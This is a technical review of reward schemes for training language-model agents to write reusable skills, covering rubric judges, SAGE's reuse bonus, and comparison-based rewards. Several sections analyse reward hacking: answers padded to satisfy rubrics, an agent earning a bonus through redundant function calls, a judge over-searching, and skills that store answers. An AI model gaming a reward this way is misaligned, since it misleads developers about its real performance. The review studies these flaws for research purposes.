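Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied were rejected by all three panel members, giving more weight to more important criteria. In a separate comparison, judges rated the answers of the trained and untrained models on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubric.

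| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality without a rubric, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
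| Change in overall quality without a rubric, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected a far smaller share of the new credits, and that share did not grow during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but larger models trained with the weaker judge showed the same rise in rejected credits.

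The choice of judge matters because some skill systems use fairly small models. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is close in total size to the Qwen3-32B judge in SkillOS and in Yu and colleagues' system. It agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of medical criteria and nearly always erred by being too generous. Qwen3-32B may not be as unreliable, since the two models differ and Yu and colleagues' judge did well on a narrower task, but these results are a reason to test a judge on the specific artifacts it will score.

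Even with the stronger judge, training made the answers worse overall. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, but less concise, less relevant and less accurate.

The main problem here was the rubric, which a better judge cannot fix. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Under such rubrics, a model can earn more by adding material, even if some of it is false or irrelevant.

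*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in medical consultations. Training raised the answers' coverage of the required content by five percentage points but lowered their appropriateness by 28. Judges from two other model families, which did not see the rubric, preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found less damage, so a developer who uses related models for training and evaluation may underestimate the problem.

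A rubric for skills could have the same flaw. If it awards points for covering edge cases and giving warnings, the writer can score higher by adding sections that the executor doesn't need. This might help explain why the SkillOS writer added generic sections of tips early in training, although Ouyang and colleagues do not attribute these sections to the judge.

Rubric rewards can also improve results. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) added a rubric to other rewards for a system that retrieves documents and answers questions from them. On a scale from 0 to 1, its measure of answer quality rose from 0.743 to 0.755, and scores from a separate judge that did not use the rubric rose from 0.637 to 0.648. The gains are small, but a second judge from another model family also preferred the results, as did both judges when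 the system retrieved more documents. The rubric may have helped because it was only part of the reward.

### Several judges, reference answers and changing rubrics

Using several judges could remove errors that are peculiar to one model, but a vote won't remove a mistake that most of the judges share. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation, so their study doesn't show what happens when a model trains against a panel. It does suggest that some errors would remain, because the two training judges made similar mistakes. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or addressed the right topic without making the specific claim. These kinds of error occurred in nearly identical proportions, although the weaker judge made about seven times as many errors.

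Yang and colleagues' stronger judge was also expensive, at about 20 times the price of GPT-4o-mini, so they used it for periodic checks rather than for every training answer.

A judge with a reference answer can check facts instead of relying on how convincing a text sounds. But Yu and colleagues' judge had the correct answer and still disagreed with the experts about the utility of 15 of the 100 notes. Reference answers also work better for notes on a known question than for skills, because a skill has to help with many tasks and no single answer can show whether its advice is good. Ye and colleagues give their judge web pages instead, which can show whether a claim has a source but not whether an executor needs the claim.

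Developers could also change the rubric during training, because a fixed rubric becomes less informative once the model can satisfy it. For one trained model in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score could not distinguish between the answers in those groups.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose updating rubrics during training, but do not test the idea. Yang and colleagues tested a simpler change. At each training step, they ignored a random selection of criteria, the same ones for every answer in a group. Ignoring about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. This method also cannot penalize a fault that no criterion in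 the rubric covers.

Another option is to stop training before the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. But the method can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the stronger judge, the gap kept shrinking until training ended, although judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

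## Bonuses for reusing a skill successfully

A developer can wait for the next task and give the agent a bonus if it uses a saved skill and succeeds, rather than have a judge read the skill and guess whether it will help. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a system built around this idea.

### Two similar tasks in a chain

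SAGE's agent works in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including a phone, a music service and the payment app Venmo. The agent completes tasks by writing Python code that operates the apps. AppWorld groups its 750 tasks into scenarios of three, which have similar instructions but different simulated users. In one scenario, the first task is to text any of the user's parents and siblings who don't have a Venmo account, and the second is to do the same for siblings and roommates.

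The skills are Python functions. The agent writes a function for part of the task and immediately calls it, instead of operating the apps one command at a time. The system saves the function if it runs without an error, even if the agent later fails the task.

For each training rollout, the system picks two tasks from one scenario. The agent starts the first with an empty skill bank. For the second, its prompt includes the functions from the first task, and it can call them or write new code. After each task, a program checks the final state of the apps and returns the outcome reward, a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the task the agent completed.

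In the Venmo scenario, an early version of the agent, trained only to imitate examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a function that found family members without Venmo accounts. The function couldn't find roommates, and the agent failed both tasks. After reinforcement learning, the agent wrote a function that accepts any type of relationship, and it completed the second task by calling five functions from the first.

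### How the bonus works

If *r*¹ and *r*² are the outcome rewards for the two tasks, the full rewards are

$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\cdot u$$

$$R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\cdot u$$

Here *u* is 1 if the agent uses a skill from the first task during the second, and 0 otherwise. The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets a bonus of 1 on the second task if it succeeds at that task using a skill from the first. If it also succeeded at the first task, it gets a bonus of 1 there too. This is an example of gating, which means giving a heuristic reward only when a condition, usually task success, is also met.

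If every failure scores 0, the possible rewards are:

| First task | Second task | Reward for first | Reward for second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds with a skill from the first | 2 | 2 |
| Succeeds | Succeeds without one | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 1 | 0 |
| Fails | Succeeds with a skill from the first | 0 | 2 |
| Fails | Succeeds without one | 0 | 1 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 | 0 |

The bonus on the first task addresses the delay in judging a skill, because a function that helps with the second task raises the reward for the attempt that produced it. But the credit is coarse, as in SkillOS, because the bonus reinforces useless functions from that attempt equally.

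SAGE groups eight chains on the same two tasks. It compares first attempts only with each other, does the same for second attempts, and subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

### What gating leaves open

The gate prevents the agent from earning a bonus by calling old functions and failing. Without it, a failed attempt that used a skill would earn a reward of 1, the same as a success without one. The agent would then receive at least as much reward for using a skill as for working without one, even if the skill always caused failure.

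Gating does not, however, ensure that reuse earns more only when it helps. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of second tasks unaided, but on only 50% when it uses a skill. It earns 0.8 on average unaided and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 with the skill, so the worse method earns more. In general, if *p* is the success rate with the skill and *q* is the rate without it, reuse earns more whenever 2*p* > *q*, so a skill can nearly halve the agent's success rate and still increase its average reward. This problem follows from the formula, but Wang and colleagues did not observe it.

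The same thing happens when GRPO compares attempts. Suppose that, in a group of eight second-task attempts, four use a skill and two of those succeed, while three of the four unaided attempts succeed. With the bonus, the mean reward is 0.875, and the attempts with a skill have an average advantage of +0.125, compared with −0.125 for the unaided attempts. With outcome reward alone, the two averages are reversed. The bonus therefore changes which behavior earns the most. Potential-based shaping, another way of adding rewards, avoids this side effect by construction.

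The size of the problem depends on partial credit and on the size of the bonus. AppWorld gives partial credit, so a failed attempt loses less reward. If failed attempts earn 0.5 on average, reuse in the first example has the higher expected reward once its success rate exceeds about 27%, instead of 40%. A smaller bonus raises the threshold, to about 73% with a bonus of 0.1 and no partial credit.

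*ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rewards for mathematics problems: 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct answer without a skill and 2 for a correct answer with one. Li and colleagues note that correct answers without a skill can receive a negative advantage when the group also contains correct answers that used one. This happens whenever the group's mean reward exceeds 1, so training can discourage correct solutions just for not using a skill. They intend this to encourage skill use. The full system beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.9 percentage points on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, but that comparison doesn't isolate the bonus.

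The agent might also earn the bonus without relying on the skill. According to *Amazon Science SAGE*, an independent review of the released code, the program detects reuse by counting the names of earlier functions in the agent's new code, so incidental or redundant calls also count. An agent that can already solve the second task could double its reward by adding one harmless call to an old function. CODESKILL, another system, instead checks whether the agent followed the skill.

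Even a relevant skill often makes no difference to the result. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) compared runs with and without a skill on 199 tasks. When the skill was relevant but not the best choice, 169 of the runs had the same result as without it but used more tokens and time. The same was true in 142 cases even with the correct skill. SAGE's formula would give the bonus to every successful run among these in which the agent called the skill.

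Using a skill badly can be worse than ignoring it. *Skill-Use* (2026) repeated the tasks from 779 runs in which an agent had invoked a particular skill, this time with skills disabled. The agent had completed more of the task than it did without skills when it followed the skill closely, but less when it followed the skill only partly or incorrectly. One reason was that it committed to the skill's tools or format without carrying out the full procedure. A bonus for calling a skill can distinguish these cases only through the final result, which, as we have seen, may not be enough.

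### What the bonus changed on AppWorld

Wang and colleagues compared the bonus with outcome reward alone and with a chain-based reward, which added 1 to the reward for each task when both tasks succeeded, whether or not the agent reused a skill. They also tested the trained agent with its skill bank kept empty. A scenario counts as complete only if the agent succeeds at all three of its tasks.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Average steps |
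|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the reuse bonus | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| Trained with outcome reward only | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 |
| Trained with the chain-based reward | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 |
| Trained with the reuse bonus, tested without skills | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 |
| Before reinforcement learning, tested without skills | 54.8% | 39.9% | 13.5 |

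The reuse bonus gave the best results, but the differences are small. The test set contains 168 tasks in 56 scenarios, and the agent completed about four more tasks, or three more scenarios, with the bonus than with outcome reward alone. Each figure is an average of three test runs of one trained model, so the reported spread of 1 to 2 points doesn't include variation between training runs.

Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning did not depend on having skills available. Wang and colleagues found that task completion rose by 16.8 points with skills and by 16.6 points with the skills removed. The model, which both writes and uses the skills, evidently became better at operating the apps.

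The skills did help the agent complete whole scenarios. Reinforcement learning raised the scenario completion rate by 19.0 points with skills and by 14.9 without them. The trained agent's skills added 5.9 points to that rate but only 0.6 to the rate for individual tasks, because its successes became more concentrated in the same scenarios. A function that works for one task in a scenario is likely to work for the other two, so reuse made the agent more likely to complete all three. Skills also cut the number of steps by about a quarter.

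Wang and colleagues report that SAGE completed 8.9 percentage points more scenarios and used 59% fewer tokens than an agent trained with ordinary GRPO and no skills. But SAGE had first learned to imitate 1,129 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the baseline had not. When the researchers gave the baseline the same start, it completed 51.2% of scenarios, still fewer than SAGE, but used 1,284 tokens per task, compared with SAGE's 1,475. The saving in tokens therefore seems to come from imitating Claude.

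According to an appendix on skill use, the agent trained with the bonus wrote more skills and used them more often than the agents trained with the other two rewards. But when the agents used skills, they succeeded at about the same rate under all three rewards.

The chain-based reward led to even less skill use than outcome reward alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that early in training the agent often completed both tasks without reusing anything, and the extra reward reinforced that habit. Developers who want more reuse therefore have good reason to tie the bonus to reuse itself.

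These results show no sign that the agent sacrificed success for the bonus. If it had begun using many unsuitable skills, its success rate when using them would probably have fallen. But AppWorld was a favorable setting, because by default the agent received only skills from the same scenario, which were likely to suit the task.

In another test, a search instead picked the five skills from the whole bank that best matched the task's description. Task completion fell to 66.3%, below the 71.4% that the agent achieved with no skills, while scenario completion was 56.0%, slightly higher than without skills. An agent with a strong habit of reuse may do worse when the available skills don't fit. The test can't show that the bonus caused the drop, since it didn't include an agent trained without the bonus. A simpler search that matched the wording of the task did almost as well as using the scenario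 labels, but tasks in the same AppWorld scenario have nearly the same wording.

Longer chains did not help either. Wang and colleagues extended the formula so that a task could earn one bonus for using an earlier skill and another for writing a skill that at least one later task used successfully. A skill that helped with five later tasks would therefore earn the same writing bonus as one that helped once. With chains of three tasks, the agent completed 70.6% of tasks and 54.8% of scenarios, and training took more resources. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The first task produced most of the useful skills and so collected most of the writing bonuses. By the third task, the eight chains in a group had quite different skill banks, which made comparing them less fair.

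### Paying for tool use with and without success

Evidence from a related problem shows why developers use a gate. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that can look up facts in Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical papers before choosing the better of two long answers. Training this judge, like training an agent to write skills, raises the question of whether to reward only the final result or also the steps that should lead to it.

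The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \mathrm{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\cdot\lambda\cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

where *R*<sub>EM</sub> is 1 if the judge picks the right answer and *R*<sub>tool</sub> is 1 if it chooses the right search tool. The sign term is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, so it acts as the gate. The weight *λ* is 0.5.

When Hu and colleagues removed the tool reward, the judge searched less, tended to decide from memory, and became less accurate. They call this lazy searching. This may be because a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so it can earn a fair amount of outcome reward without searching.

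When Hu and colleagues kept the tool reward but removed the gate, the judge searched excessively in both training and later tests. They describe this as reward hacking and suggest that the judge could get too much reward for choosing the right tool even when its decision was wrong. Restoring the gate prevented the problem. The gate may not be the only difference between the two versions, because the reported range of the ungated reward, −0.5 to 1.5, implies that it also penalized wrong tool choices.

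Doubling the weight to 1 while keeping the gate made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, which suggests that the exact size of a gated bonus matters little, at least for this task. But *R*<sub>tool</sub> depends on whether the judge chose the right tool, while SAGE's bonus can be earned with any skill from the first task. Hu and colleagues' result therefore supports gating in general but doesn't show whether a large bonus for any successful reuse is safe.

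### Deriving every reward from task success

Another response is to stop rewarding reuse directly. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) trains a model to search for skills and use them, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It gives no reward for retrieving the skill that developers consider correct, because labels for the correct skill are hard to collect at scale and rewarding one choice could stop the model from finding other skills that work as well.

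In Skill1, Shi and colleagues have one model search for skills, use them and write new ones. They argue against rewarding these abilities from different sources, such as task success for one and a judge's score for another. The agent's success depends on all three together, so inconsistent rewards can train the model toward conflicting behaviors. The calculation for SAGE shows how this might happen, since the reuse bonus can favor a skill that a reward for task success would discourage.

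Skill1 therefore derives all its rewards from task success. For using a skill, the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. For choosing skills, the system keeps a running success score *U* for each skill, which it updates after every run that retrieves the skill:

$$U \leftarrow 0.95\,U + 0.05\,r$$

A skill with a score of 0.80 moves to 0.81 after a success and to 0.76 after a failure. The agent ranks the five skills the search retrieves and gets a higher reward when its ranking agrees with their scores. One skill, with a score of 0.951 after 593 uses, contained advice to heat plates in the microwave because the stove burners might not work.

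These scores come from task success, but they don't measure how much a skill contributes to it. The system updates the scores of all five retrieved skills after each run, although only the top-ranked one goes into the agent's prompt. A useless skill can therefore gain a high score if the search retrieves it for easy tasks, or alongside a better skill. The agent can also earn the ranking reward for a good ranking in a run that fails.

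To discourage skills that add nothing to the bank, Shi and colleagues subtract the best retrieved skill's score from the run's result in the reward for writing. But GRPO compares runs of the same task, so the subtraction affects the comparison only when the runs retrieve different skills with different top scores. If every run has a top score of 0.9, for example, success earns 0.1 and failure earns −0.9, and the difference is still 1.

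The additional rewards nevertheless seem to help. Shi and colleagues give the rewards for ranking and writing a weight of 0.3 each, and tested versions without them on ALFWorld:

| Version of Skill1 | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 97.5% |
| Without the writing reward | 94.9% |
| Without the ranking reward | 94.0% |
| Without either | 90.2% |
| Storing raw records instead of written skills | 92.4% |
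| Without a skill bank | 80.9% |

The full method's success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points over three training runs, so these gaps are more convincing than those in SkillOS. The version without either additional reward still learned from task success and reached 90.2%. This suggests that task success alone was not enough to train the separate abilities well, and that the additional rewards helped even though they are imperfect estimates of a skill's value.

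The drop without a skill bank was large in Skill1 and small in SAGE, but the two experiments tested different things. Wang and colleagues took away the SAGE agent's skills only during testing, after the model had trained with them. Skill1 was compared with a model that trained without a bank, so the drop includes whatever the model learned from having skills during training, as well as the help they gave during the test.

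None of these versions directly tests the argument against mixed sources. A direct test would, for example, replace one of Skill1's rewards with a judge's score and leave everything else the same. The closest comparison is with RetroAgent, an earlier system that uses separate rewards and reached 94.9% on ALFWorld. Skill1 scored 2.6 points higher, a statistically significant difference, but RetroAgent also does not train its model to choose skills. Shi and colleagues found that leaving selection out of Skill1 lowered its score by 5.7 points, so the lack of selection training alone could explain the gap.

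## Rewards from comparing results with and without the artifact

A developer can reward a skill's marginal utility, which is the difference between the executor's results with the skill and without it. Skill1's success scores don't measure how much a skill adds.

### Gain over a baseline

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, used such a reward to train a model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write skills for coding agents. The model reads records of past coding runs and produces short text files, each with a title, a condition for using the skill, and a list of rules. Some skills cover a whole kind of task, such as diagnosing why a Java project won't build. Others cover a single event, such as a build failing because a package of test code is missing. The skill for that failure includes a warning against rerunning the build with the tests skipped, because skipping them often prevents the build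 tool from creating the package.

To score a new skill, the system searches a pool of training tasks for ones that match the skill's text and picks one of them. A frozen executor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, attempts the task once with the skill in its prompt. It has already attempted every task in the pool four times without skills, and the average of those four results is the baseline. The reward is

$$R = 0.25\,R_Q + R_A\,(V - b)$$

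where *V* is the result with the skill, from 0 to 1, and *b* is the baseline. *R*<sub>Q</sub> is a judge's score for the quality of the text, and *R*<sub>A</sub> is a judge's score for how closely the executor followed the skill. GPT-5.4-mini produces both scores by answering yes-or-no questions, and each score is the share of answers that are yes. For *R*<sub>A</sub> there are eight questions, including whether at least two steps of the run match different rules in the skill.

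The factor *R*<sub>A</sub> is there because an executor can succeed while ignoring the skill. Suppose the judge gives a skill 0.8 for quality and the executor solved the task in two of its four baseline runs:

| What the executor does | *R*<sub>A</sub> | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the skill and succeeds | 0.75 | 1 | 0.575 |
| Ignores the skill and succeeds | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ignores the skill and fails | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
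| Follows the skill and fails | 0.75 | 0 | −0.175 |

Comparing results with and without the skill fixes the main weakness of SAGE's reuse bonus. Under that bonus, the skill in the earlier example received a higher reward even though it cut success from 80% to 50%. With the comparison, its average gain would be −0.3, which is then multiplied by how closely the executor followed the skill.

### What the judge still decides

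A plausible skill still receives the quality term, 0.2 in the example, when the executor ignores it. This is useful early in training, because few skills change the result of a long coding task and the writer needs something to learn from. But if the executor ignores all six skills in a group, their rewards differ only in the judge's quality scores. The low weight of 0.25 does little to limit the effect of those scores, because Li and colleagues divide by the group's standard deviation, which turns small differences in quality into full-sized advantages.

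The writer can also skip a record that contains nothing worth saving, add a new skill to the bank, or drop the new skill. These choices produce no new text to test, so the reward is just the judge's score, at a weight higher than 0.25, and it doesn't measure whether a dropped skill would have helped. When the writer merges two skills, the executor does test the result. The higher weight also matters because a group can contain both skips and new skills. At a weight of 1, for instance, a skip that the judge scored at 0.8 would earn more than the successful skill in the table.

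Even the measured gain depends partly on a judge, through *R*<sub>A</sub>. The judge sees a summary of the run's result along with the record, although it is instructed not to reward success. Suppose it still finds more signs of compliance in successful runs and gives them 0.8 on average, compared with 0.4 for failures. If the executor succeeds half the time with or without the skill, successes add 0.2 to the average reward and failures subtract only 0.1, so a useless skill has an average gain of 0.1. This follows from the formula, but Li and colleagues did not observe it.

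The baseline can be wrong as well. An executor that solves a task 30% of the time will fail all four baseline runs about 24% of the time. When that happens, every skill the system later tests on that task will seem about 30 percentage points better than it is, because the system computes each baseline only once.

### What training on the gain achieved

The trained writer's skills raised the average pass rate from 29.32% to 40.35% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the executor. The average covers four sets of tasks: setting up Python projects, setting up Java projects, fixing reported bugs, and solving problems in a command-line terminal. Some sets are small. The Python set has 43 projects, so its rise from 7.0% to 18.6% was five more successes.

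Reinforcement learning accounts for about half of the gain. The writer was first trained to imitate skills and decisions produced by GPT-5.4-mini, and after that stage the pass rate was 34.5%. Skills that GPT-5.4-mini wrote itself from a fixed prompt gave 35.3%. Reinforcement learning made the clearest difference on the terminal problems, which did not appear in training. The pass rate on these was 25.9% without skills, 24.7% with skills from the imitation-trained writer, and 36.5% with skills from the fully trained writer.

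During the last phase of training, the average execution gain rose from 0.004 in the first 20 steps to 0.158 around step 200. Judged quality rose earlier and levelled off after about 100 steps. By then, the writer seems to have learned most of what it could from the judge's questions while still learning from the test runs. Li and colleagues tested versions without certain kinds of skill or stages of bank maintenance, but not versions without parts of the reward, so their results can't show how much the quality score, the compliance score or the comparison with the baseline contributed.

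### Testing one edit at a time

Shen, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the comparison to a single edit. In their system, Skill-α, the writer builds one skill file as it reads through a document or records of past runs. At each step it sees the current file and the next piece of evidence, then can create, update, merge or prune sections, or leave the file unchanged.

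The rollback reward tests each edit to a skill on a query that the writer has not seen. GPT-4o, the frozen executor, answers the query once with the old skill, as a control, and once with each edited skill. The eight candidate actions in a group share the same control run. An edit earns 1 if its result is strictly better than the control's, and 0 otherwise. Leaving the skill unchanged earns 1 only if no valid edit in the group beats the control.

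Comparing the edited skill with the old one, rather than with no skill at all, isolates the effect of the latest edit. A useless new paragraph should not earn credit for good advice that was already in the file. But comparing a single run of each version is very noisy. Suppose GPT-4o succeeds half the time with the old skill, and a useless edit doesn't change that. There is still a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that the run with the old skill fails and the run with the edited skill succeeds, which makes the edit look like an improvement.

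### Why a noisy comparison can still teach

For tasks with a simple pass or fail, Shen and colleagues prove that the expected reward of an edit is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = (1 - q)\,p$$

where *q* is the success rate with the old skill and *p* is the success rate with the edited one. Every edit in the group faces the same old skill, so the factor 1 − *q* is the same for all of them. The edit with the highest success rate therefore has the highest expected reward, provided that the old skill sometimes fails.

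For example, if the old skill succeeds half the time, an edit that raises success to 70% wins 35% of the time, compared with 25% for a useless edit and 15% for one that lowers success to 30%. When a group contains the 70% edit and a useless one, their rewards are equal in 75% of cases. The better edit gets the higher reward in 17.5% of cases and the useless one in 7.5%. Training on any one group may therefore reinforce the wrong edit, but over many groups it reinforces better edits more.

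More runs would make this learning much more efficient. The table shows what would happen if the executor ran each version eight times and the edited version had to succeed more often than the unedited one.

| Success rate with the edit (50% with the old skill) | Wins with one run each | Wins with eight runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 72% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 30% | 15% | 14% |

A useless edit would win more often because exact ties would be rarer, but the gap between its win rate and that of a helpful edit would grow from 10 percentage points to 32. This would also take more compute, and reinforcement learning for Skill-α already took 443 hours of GPU time, not counting the runs by GPT-4o.

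For tasks that a judge scores, the proof must make the stronger assumption that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every edit. A judge that favors long answers would violate it, because edits that make the executor wordier would win more often than they should. GPT-5.5 scored one of the benchmarks, CL-Bench, in both training and testing, so such a bias could have inflated the results. Shen and colleagues checked for this by training with Claude Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge instead, while GPT-5.5 still graded the test. With GPT-4o as the executor, the results were slightly better than when GPT-5.5 judged both training and testing.

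### When the best action is to change nothing

The ranking result applies only to edits. Leaving the file unchanged earns the reward whenever the control run succeeds, because no edit can then do strictly better, and also when every run in the group fails. The expected reward for changing nothing is therefore at least *q*, the old skill's success rate. If the old skill succeeds half the time, an edit that raises success to 90% has an expected reward of 0.45, while changing nothing has at least 0.5. Once *q* reaches 50%, improving the skill never earns the writer more on average than leaving it alone.

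Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing hard queries. On two of their three training benchmarks, the queries come from tasks that GPT-4o had failed or only partly completed, so the old skill should usually fail. This appears to have worked. During training, the writer chose to change nothing 11.5% of the time, and only 9.5% of those choices earned the reward, so the old skill was rarely the best option.

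On pass-or-fail tasks, the control run mostly determines which groups of edits the writer learns from and when the writer should leave the file alone. It has less effect on how the edits rank. If the control run fails, each edit's reward is its own result. If the control run succeeds, every edit gets 0, including one that breaks a working skill.

The choice of reward nevertheless made a large difference. Shen and colleagues compared the rollback reward with a direct reward, which is based only on the result with the edited skill, not on a comparison with the control. CL-Bench tests learning from documents, SpreadsheetBench tests spreadsheet editing, and tau2-bench tests customer service. All figures are pass rates with GPT-4o as the executor.

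| Version | CL-Bench | SpreadsheetBench | tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 8.6% | 18.0% | 33.3% |
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 15.5% | 44.2% |
| Direct reward | 3.7% | 17.0% | 46.7% |
| Direct reward, must always edit | 5.1% | 19.0% | 48.3% |
| Rollback reward, must always edit | 9.6% | 22.0% | 53.3% |
| Rollback reward, cannot merge or prune | 4.7% | 20.0% | 39.2% |
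| Full method | 10.4% | 27.5% | 55.8% |

The direct reward added little to what the writer had learned by imitation. With that reward, the writer mostly chose to change nothing, presumably because an unchanged skill gets the same reward the old one would have. The rollback reward was better by 3.0 to 5.0 points even when the writer had to edit at every step, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on how it scores leaving the skill unchanged. One possible reason is that it ignores groups in which the old skill already succeeded. Edits in those groups can't improve on the old skill's result, and many of the differences between the edits' results are noise.

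Being unable to merge or prune also hurt the writer, which scored five points lower on tau2-bench after reinforcement learning than before. This suggests that a writer that can only add and update eventually fills the file with redundant or conflicting advice.

These versions seem to be single training runs, but Shen and colleagues trained the full method three times, with different random seeds and test queries, and its results were stable. It averaged 56.7% on tau2-bench, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 48.6% for the best of three competing methods. On SpreadsheetBench, Skill-α averaged 26.7%, barely above the 26.2% for skills that GPT-4o wrote from Anthropic's published skill-writing instructions.

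### Selecting failures and trying again

Skill-α runs a fresh control for each group, whereas *SkillMentor* reuses an old result as its baseline, which makes a useless skill look better than it is. SkillMentor's writer explores a simulated environment and invents eight tasks. A strong reference model and the frozen executor both attempt each task, and the system picks the one with the largest gap between their scores. The writer then reads the executor's failed run and writes eight candidate skills. The executor retries the task with each candidate, and the best one enters the bank if it raises the score by more than 0.5 over the failed run.

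The threshold of 0.5 is less strict than it looks, because the system chose the task after the executor did badly on it, and some of those bad results are bad luck. Suppose scores are either 0 or 1 and the executor normally succeeds half the time. After a failure, a useless skill passes the test 50% of the time, compared with 25% if the task had not been selected for that failure. With eight useless candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 99.6%. Even if the executor normally succeeds only 10% of the time, the chance is 57%. A second run without any skill would reveal most of these cases, because it would show how often the executor recovers unaided.

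Actual scores range from 0 to 1 and come from a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so these chances are only a guide. Luck in the starting score affects the reward for writing less than it affects the admission test, because all eight candidates share the same starting score and the error cancels out when GRPO compares them.

The system also deletes a skill from the bank when the success rate on tasks for which it was retrieved falls below 5%. This rule doesn't compare results with and without the skill. One of the executors, Qwen3.5-4B, completes 24.4% of AppWorld tasks without skills, so a skill that does nothing would normally stay far above the limit. But a skill that raised success on very hard tasks from 1% to 4% would be deleted. In practice the exact limit made little difference, since limits of 2%, 5% and 10% all gave accuracies between 34.2% and 35.1%.

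Skills admitted by luck don't seem to have ruined the bank. The full system raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AppWorld from 24.4% to 35.1%. Without the reward for writing skills, accuracy rose to only 30.3%. *SkillMentor* also gives examples of how some skills helped. In one, the executor tried to import 26 notes but crashed while extracting a password, then mishandled an error message and imported only one. With a skill that contained the correct line of code, it imported them all. This is better evidence than a higher score from one pair of runs, which could be luck, because the record shows the executor avoiding the specific mistake that the skill addressed.

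### Skills that store the answer

More runs can't fix answer leakage, which is when an artifact passes a test because it contains the answer. Suppose an agent must find how much a user spent on taxis in March. A skill written from that run could explain how to search for and add up the payments, or it could state that the total was $412. The second version will probably do better if the executor tries the same task again, and more runs would still show that gain because it is real, but the skill is useless on any other task.

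*SkillMentor* can have this problem because it tests each skill on the task that inspired it. One of its published skills gives a general rule for turning off recurring alarms, except those for essential habits and personal meetings, but also lists exceptions by name, including "Water Plants" and "Clean the House". Those names fit one simulated user's phone and may not help on another's. The bank could fill up with skills too narrow to be useful, though such leakage doesn't directly affect the benchmark results, since the writer invented the training tasks itself.

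In Vishe, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-R1*, improvement on a single task is the explicit goal. A frozen GPT-4o-mini attempts a task several times with a starting skill, and a program checks the answers. A trained writer, Qwen3-4B, reads the attempts and their scores and revises the skill. GPT-4o-mini then tries the same task again, and the cycle repeats. The advantage for run *i* with the skill from round *g* is

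$$A_{g,i} = (r_{g,i} - \bar r_g) + \lambda\,(\bar r_g - \bar r_{g-1})$$

where *r* is a run's score and the bar marks the average over all runs with the same skill. The part in the first brackets compares runs that used the same skill. Since those differences add up to zero and all the runs share one skill, under the stated objective they cancel out when training updates the writer, except when the limit on the size of an update comes into play. The writer therefore learns almost entirely from whether the new skill did better than the previous one on the same task.

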